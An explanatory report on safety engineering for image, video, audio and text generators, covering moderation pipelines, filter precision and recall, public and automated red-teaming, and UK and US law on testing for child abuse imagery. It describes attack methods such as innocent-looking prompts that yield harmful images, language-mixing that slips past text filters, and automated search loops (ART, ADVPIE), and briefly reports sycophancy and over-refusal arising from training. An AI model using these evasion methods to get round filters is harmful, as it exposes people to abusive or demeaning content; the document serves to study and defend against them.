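# Safety engineering for deployed image, video, audio and text generators: red-teaming, guardrails and failures found after training

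## How a generative service is built, tested and filtered

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. A company that offers such a model to the public builds a service around it, with an app or website, a policy on what people may make, and software that enforces the policy. Safety engineering for these services means finding harmful or faulty output, blocking it while the user waits, and detecting afterwards what got through. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail. A guardrail is any check that blocks, changes or interrupts a request or an output, and a product's guardrails together are called its safety stack.

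Scale shapes most of this work. OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). By OpenAI's count, people used its models to make more than 3 billion images a week in September 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026) and 4 billion a week by November (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026), which is more than half a billion a day. Human reviewers cannot look at so many images, so software makes nearly all the decisions. At this volume, a fault that affects one image in a million occurs several hundred times a day.

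### The path of a request

When a user uploads a photograph of a friend and asks an image service to put her on a beach, the service first checks the photograph. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes two techniques for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in uploads. Hash matching compares an upload with digital fingerprints of images that people have already verified as CSAM, so it cannot recognise a new image. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, estimates whether an unfamiliar image is CSAM. OpenAI runs both on uploads, with hashes and a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn. *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes the same combination at Runway, which sells video generation.

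Services also check the typed request. OpenAI offers developers a free classifier for this, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists its outputs: an overall yes or no, a flag and a score for each category of harm, and, where relevant, whether the text or the picture triggered the flag. Developers can use the scores to set a threshold above which the service blocks a request. The classifier judges violence and self-harm in both text and pictures, but harassment, hate and sexual content involving minors in text only, so a service that relied on it alone would not check images for those categories. A larger model that reasons through a written policy can do the same job but takes more time and computing, as OpenAI acknowledges of its own version.

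If the request passes, the generator runs. It may refuse, or make something milder than the user asked for. The service then checks the result, because harmless words can still lead to a forbidden picture. The photograph adds content that the text never mentions, and the model fills in every detail the user left open. An image service can hold back the finished picture until this check ends. Text and live speech usually reach the user while the model is still producing them, so the service has to check fragments and cut the answer off partway if one fails. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks both before and after generation in ChatGPT's image generator. A system card is a developer's published account of a product's risks, tests and safeguards.

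The service may mark the file as machine-made when delivering it. OpenAI attaches metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. These marks help people recognise the picture as machine-made once it has left the service, but they do not block any content.

The service also keeps logs, which allow checks that would take too long while a user waits. Software and human reviewers can examine many requests from one account and find a pattern that no single request reveals, and other users can report what they have seen. The provider then acts on violations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes OpenAI's escalating penalties. When a user tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT shows a warning, and OpenAI removes the conversation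 and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. Runway is stricter and permanently bans users for any violation of its policy on sexual content involving children.

### How the generators produce output

A text generator works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes everything written so far, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, usually with some randomness, and appends it. Engineers call this autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a harmful answer can be very unlikely but still possible. The same prompt may give an acceptable answer ninety-nine times and a bad one the hundredth, so a tester who tries each prompt once will probably miss the bad one.

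Many image generators use diffusion instead. In training, the developer adds noise to real pictures and the model learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of many steps, guided by the user's text, so the whole picture sharpens at once. OpenAI (2025) explained in an addendum to GPT-4o's system card that DALL·E was a diffusion model, while the image generator built into GPT-4o was autoregressive. The company declined to specify the method for Images 2.0, a successor released in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*. Outside testers therefore have to guess how that model generates images.

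Video generators commonly apply diffusion to a block of frames together, which helps keep a face or a car the same from one frame to the next. A check that looks at single frames can miss content that is visible only across the sequence. Speech generators have two common designs. In the first, a text model writes the words and a separate program reads them out in a fixed voice. In the second, the model predicts short codes for the sound itself, and a decoder turns the codes into a waveform. The second design allows more natural timing and tone, but it can also produce voices and noises that nobody selected.

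### Pre-training and post-training

All these generators get most of their abilities from pre-training, the first large-scale stage, in which the model practises predicting missing or noisy parts of an enormous collection of text, pictures or recordings. Developers can filter that collection, as OpenAI does when it uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in the training data for its image models, including sexual content involving minors. But filtering cannot rule out harmful outputs, because a model can combine things it learned separately. It can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one, and it can produce harmful images in the same way.

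Post-training is everything done after that stage to shape how the model responds. The developer may show the model good answers to imitate, or have people or other models score its answers and then adjust it to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This training changes how the model tends to use its abilities but does not reliably remove them.

ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that reasons and can search the web before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to turn unsafe requests into safe pictures. On prompts written to elicit forbidden images, 6.7% of the thinking mode's pictures broke the policy, compared with 22.0% of the ordinary mode's, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). OpenAI credits the training for the gap, but the two modes differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the training's effect.

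### Why some failures appear late

Testing can miss rare failures partly because a deployed service handles far more requests than testers can try. If a failure occurs with probability p on each request, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If it affects one ordinary request in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a service generating 4 billion images a week would produce it about 4,000 times a week. A tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. For 10,000 tests, that limit is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 1.2 million bad images a week at this volume. Red-teamers partly compensate by choosing prompts that are likely to cause failures, but they then find only the kinds of failure they thought of.

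New abilities create risks that older tests were not designed to cover. OpenAI listed photorealism and the transformation of uploaded images as sources of new risk in GPT-4o's image generator. The new ability in Images 2.0 was accurate detail, including dense text. OpenAI tested it with prompts for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous biological substances, and an expert judged that in limited cases the results were accurate enough to help. The company then applied a biological-risk policy to every input and output.

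Post-training can also make a model worse while its measured scores improve. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training on their ratings raises the average rating but makes the model more likely to agree with users, even when they are wrong. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions can also teach it to refuse harmless ones that contain the same words. A test that measures only whether the model refuses bad requests may miss both faults.

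Sometimes the product changes while the model stays the same. Images 2.5 introduced prompt sharing, which lets one person publish a prompt and others run it with their own photographs. A prompt that gave acceptable results with its creator's picture is then used with photographs of people of many different ages, faces and states of dress. If the prompt becomes popular, a rare combination of prompt and photograph becomes common within days. Images 2.6 added short animations, so the image service also has to judge sequences.

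When requests fail, users rephrase them, spread them over several turns or tell others what worked, so a fixed set of test prompts gradually becomes less representative of the requests the service receives. For its GPT-5 model, OpenAI built a harder test set of multi-turn conversations meant to represent real use, and planned to stop publishing results on the older set. OpenAI similarly warns that its Images 2.5 results apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and the configurations it tested.

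### Where the fault lies

When a bad picture reaches a user, the fault may lie in the model, the safety stack, the product design or the policy, and repairing it requires knowing which. Suppose a service delivers a realistic image of a living politician under arrest, an event that never happened. If the user asked for a picture of her at a lectern, the model failed, because it produced something nobody requested. If the user asked for the arrest and the policy forbids such images, the safety stack failed, because its checks let the image through. If the checks work well in the chat window but the company launched an editing button that bypasses them, or one that posts every result publicly by default, the product design failed, and retraining the model would not fix it. If the written policy allows fake arrests of public figures, every component worked as intended and the policy is at fault.

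Real incidents often involve a combination of model, filter and policy problems. A weak filter lets few forbidden images through if the model seldom produces them. If a strong filter blocks most of a poor model's forbidden output, the problem can go unnoticed until someone offers the same model without the filter. Excessive caution can also come from the model, the filter or the policy. Over-refusal occurs when the model refuses, or a filter blocks, a request that the policy allows. If the policy itself bans harmless requests, a better filter will only enforce that mistake more consistently.

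### Measuring a filter

Engineers describe a filter with a few ratios, and confusing them causes many of the disputes over published safety figures. Recall is the share of truly violating items that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that truly violate the policy. Prevalence is how often violations occur in real use. Precision depends on the other three:

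precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

An example with invented figures shows how strongly the prevalence of violations affects a filter's results. A service receives 100 million image requests a day, each for one image, and 1 in 10,000 violates its policy. Its filter has 96% recall and a 1% false positive rate. In one day, the filter produces these results:

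| Invented example | Violating | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,600 | 999,900 | 1,009,500 |
| Passed | 400 | 98,990,100 | 98,990,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 100,000,000 |

The filter misses 400 violations and blocks about a million acceptable requests. Only 9,600 of its 1,009,500 blocks are correct, a precision of just under 1%. For half of the blocks to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000.

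The recall in the example is realistic, at least for hard prompts. In OpenAI's test of the ordinary mode of Images 2.0, the combined checks caught 658 of 685 violating images, or 96.1%. But 22% of the images in that test were violating, because the prompts were designed to produce them. On such a test set, the invented filter would have a precision of about 96%, compared with under 1% on ordinary traffic, even though its error rates are the same in both. OpenAI cautions that its test results do not show how often real users send such prompts.

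Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but usually lowers recall too. Sending flagged items to a slower, more careful check can improve this tradeoff. Suppose the second check confirms 95% of the true violations it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the acceptable items. Wrong blocks fall from about a million a day to about 10,000, and precision rises to 48%, but missed violations more than double, from 400 to 880. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the second check does not tend to misclassify the same pictures as the first.

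To compare filters without choosing a single threshold, researchers plot precision against recall at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect filter. On text, OpenAI's free moderation classifier scores 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. These scores depend partly on how common violations are in the test data.

OpenAI's new CSAM classifier, released in November 2026, has higher precision than its existing one at roughly the same recall. In an evaluation on user uploads, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones. That means 52 flags for every 100 from the old tool, so each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be right, which agrees with OpenAI's own "about twice". Among early partners, reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags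 as previously unknown CSAM, which is a measure of precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children, which is a measure of recall. Because the two figures measure different things, they don't show that the classifier works better on drawings.

An average can also hide a large gap between groups. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed about two and a half to four times as many of the images tagged as showing Black children, as a share of each group. They add that these results depend on the test set being realistic. They also note that other makers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether those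 classifiers do better.

All of this assumes that someone knows which items truly violate the policy. For a test set, people or a strong model can label everything. OpenAI used the consensus of ten automated judgements per image for Images 2.0, and with the later Images 2.5 it acknowledged that automated labels may contain errors. In production nobody labels the items that pass, so a company cannot calculate recall or prevalence from its logs alone. It can review a random sample, or replay old conversations through a new model before release, but when violations are rare, a random sample must be very large to include enough of them. In the invented example, there are 400 violations among nearly 99 million passed images, or about one in 250,000, so reviewers would have to look at about 2.5 million images to find ten.

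## Public and automated searches for harmful images

In July 2023, researchers from Google, Harvard, the industry group MLCommons and other institutions opened Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) call such prompts "implicitly adversarial". An ordinary user can type one by accident, and a filter that checks only the prompt may not block it.

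### The Adversarial Nibbler contest

When a participant typed a prompt, the contest website returned up to twelve pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. The site shuffled the pictures and hid which model had made each one. Participants could submit a harmful picture with its prompt and report any trick the prompt used, wording that would describe the picture honestly, the kind of harm it showed, and the group of people it targeted. Five professional raters then judged the prompt and the picture. Participants earned points for each rater who considered the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, and the organisers multiplied the total by a creativity score to reward variety.

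In the first round, which ran until October 2023, 214 people tried about 12,000 different prompts, and 88 of them submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-image pairs. One person submitted more than a third of the pairs, so the researchers analyzed only a random sample of that person's entries.

Participants and raters largely agreed about nudity but hardly at all about stereotypes. Participants labelled 821 pictures as sexually explicit, and a majority of raters used that label for 769. Participants labelled 407 pictures as stereotyped or biased, but a majority of raters used that label for only 3. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they recognise as a stereotype. The raters also judged one picture at a time, which probably contributed to the disagreement, because a picture of a male surgeon reveals a stereotype only when many other pictures of surgeons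 also show men.

The researchers also ran proprietary filters on the submitted pairs, five for text and seven for images, and counted an item as unsafe if any filter gave a high probability of harm. They counted the raters' verdict as safe if at least three of the five said so. The filters and the raters disagreed on 41% of the prompts and 14% of the pictures:

| Verdict | Prompts | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
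| Raters and filters: safe | 43.9% | 25.7% |
| Raters and filters: unsafe | 14.8% | 60.6% |
| Raters: unsafe; filters: safe | 32.8% | 9.9% |
| Raters: safe; filters: unsafe | 8.6% | 3.7% |

The filters caught 31% of the prompts and 86% of the images that raters judged harmful. These rates do not describe ordinary use, because participants chose prompt-image pairs that had gone wrong. But the gap between the rates is a good reason to check the finished image as well as the prompt.

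Raters often recognised a hidden meaning that the text filters missed. Prompts that the raters considered unsafe but the filters did not flag led to an unsafe picture 87% of the time. Many entries were therefore less innocent than the contest's organisers intended. The published counts imply that only about 31% of the pairs combined a prompt the raters considered safe with a picture they considered unsafe.

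### Regional and cultural gaps

Website statistics suggest that about 58% of the participants were in North America, 21% in Asia, 13% in Europe and 7% in Latin America, with almost none in Africa. They still found that the generators depicted African and Asian landmarks less well than European and North American ones, drew people breaking the rules of their own religion, and produced demeaning pictures when a prompt named certain nationalities. The contest could not measure how common these cultural failures were, and the organisers chose not to publish results for each model.

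The generators in that first round are now several generations old, so its results are mainly of historical interest, but its prompts and method have stayed useful for longer. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the collection held 6,105 prompts after four rounds, or 3,748 without duplicates.

The largest follow-up, *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), used the same interface in places the contest had barely reached. The researchers worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab, choosing smaller cities over capitals and major hubs. Staff at each university supervised students, who attended workshops on how image generators fail and then wrote prompts about their own surroundings. The 524 participants submitted 26,139 prompt-image pairs. Only 83 of their prompts also appeared in the Nibbler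 collection.

Stereotypes and bias were the most common kind of harm in this collection. Sexual images made up a small share, though they had dominated the first Nibbler round. Many failures came from missing information about the subject. A request for a surgeon from Ghana's Ewe people produced a white man operating on a sheep. Requests for regional Indian dishes produced burgers and french fries, and the Hindu goddess Saraswati held a guitar instead of a veena.

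Other complaints do not fit the usual safety categories. Students flagged pictures of bad omens, of people wearing sandals in a temple, and of a man waving with his left hand, which the student's community considers rude. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a generator should handle these pictures. Blocking every picture that offends someone's custom would cause a lot of over-refusal, and some of the pictures matched their prompts exactly.

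The students often mixed English with a local language, as many people in these regions do in everyday speech. To test how this affected text filters, the researchers compared the filters' results on mixed prompts and on their English translations. ShieldGemma, a safety model from Google, passed the mixed versions of 39% of the prompts it flagged in English. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, passed 25%. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that mixing languages can get prompts past filters, but their table also shows many prompts that were flagged only in mixed form. Perspective flagged 20.9% of the prompts in English and 20.6% in mixed form, so mixing languages changed which prompts it flagged far more than how many. ShieldGemma's total fell slightly more, from 5.5% to 4.9%. Some of the changes may come from errors in the machine translation.

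### How the automated loop works

Automated red-teaming replaces the participant with a program. One model proposes a prompt, the target generates a picture, a judge scores the result, and the score or a comment steers the next proposal. *ART* (2024) describes an early system of this kind for image generators, built to find harm that ordinary users may meet by accident. It works in four steps:

1. A writing model receives a bland sentence about a cat, a category of harm such as violence or hate, and some related keywords. It rewrites the sentence to fit the category.
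2. The target generates a picture from the new prompt.
3. A guide model that can interpret images compares the picture with the prompt and suggests a change of wording that should bring the next picture closer to the category.
4. The writing model makes the change, and the cycle repeats for 50 rounds, at about 20 seconds each.

The researchers trained both models, the guide and the writer, on about 15,600 examples from Lexica, a public gallery of AI images. Each example paired a harmless-looking prompt with a harmful picture. After each run, separate detectors checked the prompts and discarded any that looked unsafe. The target made five pictures from each remaining prompt, and the researchers counted a success if any of six image detectors flagged at least one picture.

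By this measure, 56% of ART's prompts succeeded against Stable Diffusion 1.5, 58% against version 2.1 and 63% against the larger XL version. The researchers ran all three without their usual output filters. These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because ART deliberately tries to produce images in a chosen category of harm. When the researchers tested ordinary photo captions the same way on version 1.5, about 6% succeeded, which they attribute mainly to oversensitive detectors.

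Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, removed the training step and used the judge's ratings to guide the search directly. The judge in their system, ADVPIE, rates the prompt and the picture separately, and a prompt scores well when its wording looks harmless but its picture looks harmful. The system keeps a list of the prompts that led to the worst pictures and compares the two most recent attempts to check whether the search is making progress. It also makes the writing model more likely to choose words from high-scoring prompts, but reduces this boost as a word recurs so that the search does not keep reusing the same few words.

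The researchers started with 30 harmless prompts in each of 11 categories and refined each prompt for 20 rounds, making three pictures per round. A prompt counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation service passed its text and an image judge flagged at least one picture. They counted successes separately for three judges: Gemma 3, a small general-purpose Google model; LLaVA Guard, a model built for image safety; and Google's SafeSearch, a commercial filter. Three trained annotators also assessed 220 pairs of prompt and picture for each target.

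| Target | Gemma 3 | LLaVA Guard | SafeSearch | Majority of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.8% | 45.4% | 1.7% | 12.0% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.7% | 49.6% | 1.2% | 11.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with safety training | 30.5% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with safety training | 32.5% | 23.6% | 0.6% | 15.0% |

On the commercial Stable Diffusion service, which has its own moderation, ADVPIE's success rate was 50.5% when measured with Gemma 3 and 1.2% when measured with SafeSearch.

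### Why the success rate can mislead

ADVPIE succeeded against FLUX with 59% of its prompts according to one judge and 1% according to another. SafeSearch's numbers are low because it covers few kinds of harm, mainly sexual and violent images. Gemma's are high because Gemma 3 also served as the judge inside the loop, so the search looked for pictures that Gemma classifies as harmful, including ones it classifies wrongly. The annotators' rates would be lower in any case, because they judged single pictures, while the automated count needed only one failure in three pictures. According to Gemma and LLaVA Guard, attacks succeeded roughly half as often against the two safety-trained models as against the other two, but the annotators found no clear difference. With 220 pairs per target, the annotators' percentages are uncertain by about 4 points either way, so they could have missed a modest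 difference. None of these figures isolates the effect of safety training, because the safety-trained models derive from older versions of Stable Diffusion, which the researchers did not test without that training.

On FLUX, the annotators' figures were 11.0% for ADVPIE and 5.5% for ART. These are much lower than Gemma's figures but rank the two search methods in the same order.

Judge error can also make two equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation for a test that makes one attempt per prompt:

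expected measured rate = (recall × true rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − true rate))

Here recall and the false positive rate describe the judge. In their example, two systems both fail on half of the prompts. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it misses more failures on one and raises more false alarms on the other. The measured failure rates are therefore 46% and 60%, although the systems are equally safe. Their paper is about jailbreaking, or attempts to make text models break their own rules, but the arithmetic applies to any judge. They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each method of attack.

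They also show how much success rates depend on the number of attempts. One widely cited comparison gave its own method 392 attempts per prompt and a rival method only one. With 392 attempts, a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers highly random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best specialised attack in an earlier study had reached 88%. Generating several pictures per prompt, five in ART and three in ADVPIE, raises their success rates in the same way.

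The choice of image judge matters a great deal. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 400 generated pictures and found agreement of 59.0% for Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, 73.5% for a research classifier and 89.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. Stereotypes are much harder to detect. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) measured, in effect, how often ShieldGemma, Amazon's Rekognition and OpenAI's moderation service each give a stereotyped picture a higher score than an acceptable one. All three did so between 46% and 49% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. An automated search that relies on such a judge gets no useful guidance towards stereotypes and will report few of them, however many the generator produces.

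### Measuring variety and coverage

Even with a perfect judge, a search can reach a high success rate by finding one prompt that exploits a weakness and rewording it a thousand times. The developer then learns about only one fault, and may fix it without discovering any of the others.

Researchers therefore measure how much the prompts differ from one another, and ART does this in two ways. Self-BLEU measures how many short sequences of words each prompt shares with the rest, so a low score means varied wording. Embedding distance uses a model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar meanings close together, and averages the distances between prompts. This can reveal near-copies even if they have few words in common. ART's prompts were more varied on both measures than those of an earlier automated method.

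Coverage is the share of relevant subjects that a search reaches, such as kinds of harm, groups of people, languages or places. One way to measure it is to list the places that the prompts name and calculate the Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of all mentions that go to place i. Entropy rises with the number of places and with how evenly the mentions spread across them.

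Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues tested a combination of human and automated work on 1,000 Nibbler prompts. They sorted the participants' tricks into seven general strategies and had four language models write new versions of each prompt, which produced 27,650 prompts in about 12 hours. The number of places named in the prompts rose from 58 to 535 and the entropy from 5.28 to 7.48, equivalent to an even spread over about 39 places before and 179 after. Part of the increase was inevitable, since the new set is 28 times as large and one of the seven strategies is to swap place names. A prompt that names another country also may not test anything specific to that country.

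Their experiment also shows that a high success rate on one classifier may not hold on others. When the language models received the strategies but no human examples, 51% of the resulting pictures set off a nudity detector, the highest rate of any approach. On two broader or differently built classifiers, the rates were 12% and under 2%. When the models received both the examples and the strategies, the rates on the three classifiers were 31%, 12% and 36%, compared with 41%, 18% and 15% for the original human prompts, so the generated prompts did better only on the third classifier.

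### How instructions shape the findings

Every search also depends on what the searchers were told to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. Some testers were told only to make the model behave badly, while others were given a detailed definition of a single risk, with worked examples.

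To measure the effect, the researchers took five real instruction texts written for human testers. They rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker then produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five text models, for a planned total of 22,500 attacks. The attacker, the method of refining attacks and the automated judge stayed the same throughout.

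More detail about the target harm did not consistently help. For loss of autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2% with the vaguest instructions to 15.3% with the most specific, and for physical harm it fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level, then rose to 22.7% at the most specific. Short and long instructions (18.0% and 19.2%) did better than medium-length ones (14.9%). Instructions with worked examples had a higher success rate than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), while instructions that defined the harm had a lower rate than those that did not (15.1% against 18.7%).

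The result on detail is stronger because the researchers deliberately varied detail within every text. Examples and definitions differed only between the five original texts, which also differed in many other ways, so other differences in wording could explain either effect. The attackers were language models, and human testers might react differently to the same instructions. Still, the kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a typical factor of 1.24, close to the 1.31 for switching the target model. A low success rate may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the model's safety. Feffer and colleagues argue that developers should publish their instructions with their results, or at least describe them where the exact text would help attackers.

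### What people and programs each miss

People can recognise harms that nobody has listed. The students in Ghana and India reported failures that the submission form had no category for, and Nibbler's raters noticed hidden meanings that the text filters missed. People can also tell when a picture gets their own food, clothes or religion wrong.

Public searches never have many participants, and those who take part are rarely a representative sample. One prolific contestant shaped much of the Nibbler collection, and all the PLACES participants were university students, who are younger and more educated than their neighbours. The work can also be distressing. In Punjab, about 39% of the students used a counsellor paid for by the project. Repeating such an exercise for every new model would be slow and expensive, and the law forbids most testers from generating child abuse imagery.

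A program can repeat the same search on every new version of a model and try thousands of variations that a person would find tedious. It also spares people from looking at most of the pictures. Its weakness is the judge, because any harm the judge misses isn't counted as a success and can't guide the search. Language models also sometimes refuse to write the test prompts, as Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues found with the most sensitive material. Neither public nor automated searches can measure how often a failure occurs in real use, which requires tests based on real traffic.

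Combining public and automated searches makes sense if people find new kinds of failure and programs explore variations of each. The human examples then limit what the programs find, because a program that expands prompts from one region will mostly reproduce that region's concerns. The PLACES collection would be a much broader starting point than Nibbler was. A developer would still need people to check many of the resulting images, since Rastogi and colleagues found that existing image classifiers often disagree with the students about what is harmful.

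## Testing for child abuse imagery under the law

Public contests and automated searches both find a generator's failures by examining the pictures it makes. Developers cannot look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) this way, because in many countries a test that produced it would be a crime. British law covers pictures of real children, fakes that use a real child's likeness and wholly synthetic images, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

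Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) also warn that providing a generative model that turns out to be capable of making CSAM can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to legal risk. Their paper, *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, comes from the University of Passau and a Bavarian cybercrime prosecution office. Developers therefore have a legal reason to find out what their models can do, even though testing them for this also carries legal risk.

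### Britain's power to authorise testers

On 12 November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let approved organisations run such tests. The bill already contained a testing power limited to CSAM. The new version also covers extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and text such as advice on grooming, as the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*.

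The bill became law on 29 April 2026 as the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Section 111, in force since 29 June, allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence, but both Houses of Parliament must approve them first. The government does not appear to have made any yet. Until it does, a developer who generates an illegal image in a test still risks prosecution.

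Section 111 defines two permitted purposes. A tester may investigate whether someone made or adapted technology to create prohibited material, which would cover a suspicious model found on an offenders' forum. A tester may also check whether technology could be used to create such material, which would cover an ordinary commercial image generator. Prohibited material means material covered by a list of existing offences, which the minister can change through further regulations.

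The Act does not specify who can become a tester. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse imagery online and has it removed. AISI expects "a small number of organisations" to become testers. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says the minister could also authorise government officials. Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on individual authorisations, which the memorandum treats as administrative.

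The rules for handling the images are also still to come. The Act does not state who may view a test image, how testers must store it or when they must delete it. It allows the government to attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees to recover costs, and create offences punishable by a fine for breaking the conditions. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records Hanson's promise of "strict mandatory operational safeguards" in the House of Lords. AISI and the Home Office plan to design these safeguards with outside experts, aiming to prevent leaks, set limits on the tests and protect the researchers' wellbeing.

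The provision does not require developers to test or to seek authorisation. A safety protocol that AISI and the child-safety organisation Thorn wrote and published together in December 2025 is also voluntary. It covers training, release, hosting and moderation (Thorn, 2025).

### The American position

In the United States, the legality of a synthetic image depends on what it shows. The legal scholar Pfefferkorn (2024) writes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM, but not all of it, and that fake pornographic images of real teenage girls are among the unprotected material. The law firm Traverse Legal explains in *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* that the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography made without real children in 2002, and that a later federal statute, section 1466A, covers computer-generated images only if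 they also meet the legal standard for obscenity. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, contrasts an American decision on such images with Britain's stricter law.

These distinctions do little to help testers, who cannot know before running a prompt whether the resulting face will resemble a real child or whether a court would consider the picture obscene. In a *New York Times* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn argued that current laws do not adequately protect well-meaning testers or properly distinguish them from malicious users, and that this deters companies from testing. Companies publish little about the tests they avoid, so outsiders cannot measure the size of this effect.

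Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a law that would shield responsible testers from prosecution. She renewed the call after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of minors. According to a summary by Newser, she compared the situation with computer security, where the Justice Department began protecting good-faith researchers in 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries. Stanford research described in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* also recommends a safe harbour. Such a law could protect anyone who followed its rules, whereas Britain plans to protect only testers whom a minister has approved in advance.

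The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would direct the US standards agency NIST to issue voluntary practices for finding and removing known CSAM in training data, as the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* reported. The bill also includes limited liability protections, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. Liability protection for cleaning a dataset would not help a developer who generated an illegal image in a test.

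### What developers do instead

Most companies have had to rely on what AISI calls "indirect and imperfect methods". The first is to remove known abuse images from the training data by hash matching, which services also use to check uploads. The developer needs only a list of fingerprints, or hashes, from police or charities, not the illegal images. An exact hash matches only identical copies of a file. A perceptual hash is similar for pictures that look alike, so it can identify an image after ordinary changes such as resizing, but it occasionally matches the wrong image.

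Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* (2024) calls keeping child abuse imagery out of training data essential to helping prevent models from producing more of it. According to Tech Policy Press, many AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models whose training data contained pictures of real abuse. But hash matching can show only that a dataset contains no files from a list of known abuse files. Even a clean dataset would not prove that a model is safe, because models can combine things they learned separately.

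Classifiers can flag images that are not on any list. Developers run these classifiers on training data, on users' requests and uploads, and on generated images. Flags on generated images also give some direct evidence about the model, because they identify illegal images that it made for real users. Developers may not lawfully gather this evidence by trying to generate such images themselves. But the flags leave out any images the classifier missed, so a low count can mean either a safe model or a poor classifier. To tell these apart, someone must test the classifier on real abuse images, which few organisations may lawfully hold. There is no standard test set, and the AISI and Thorn protocol lists reliable detection, in both training data and outputs, as an unsolved problem.

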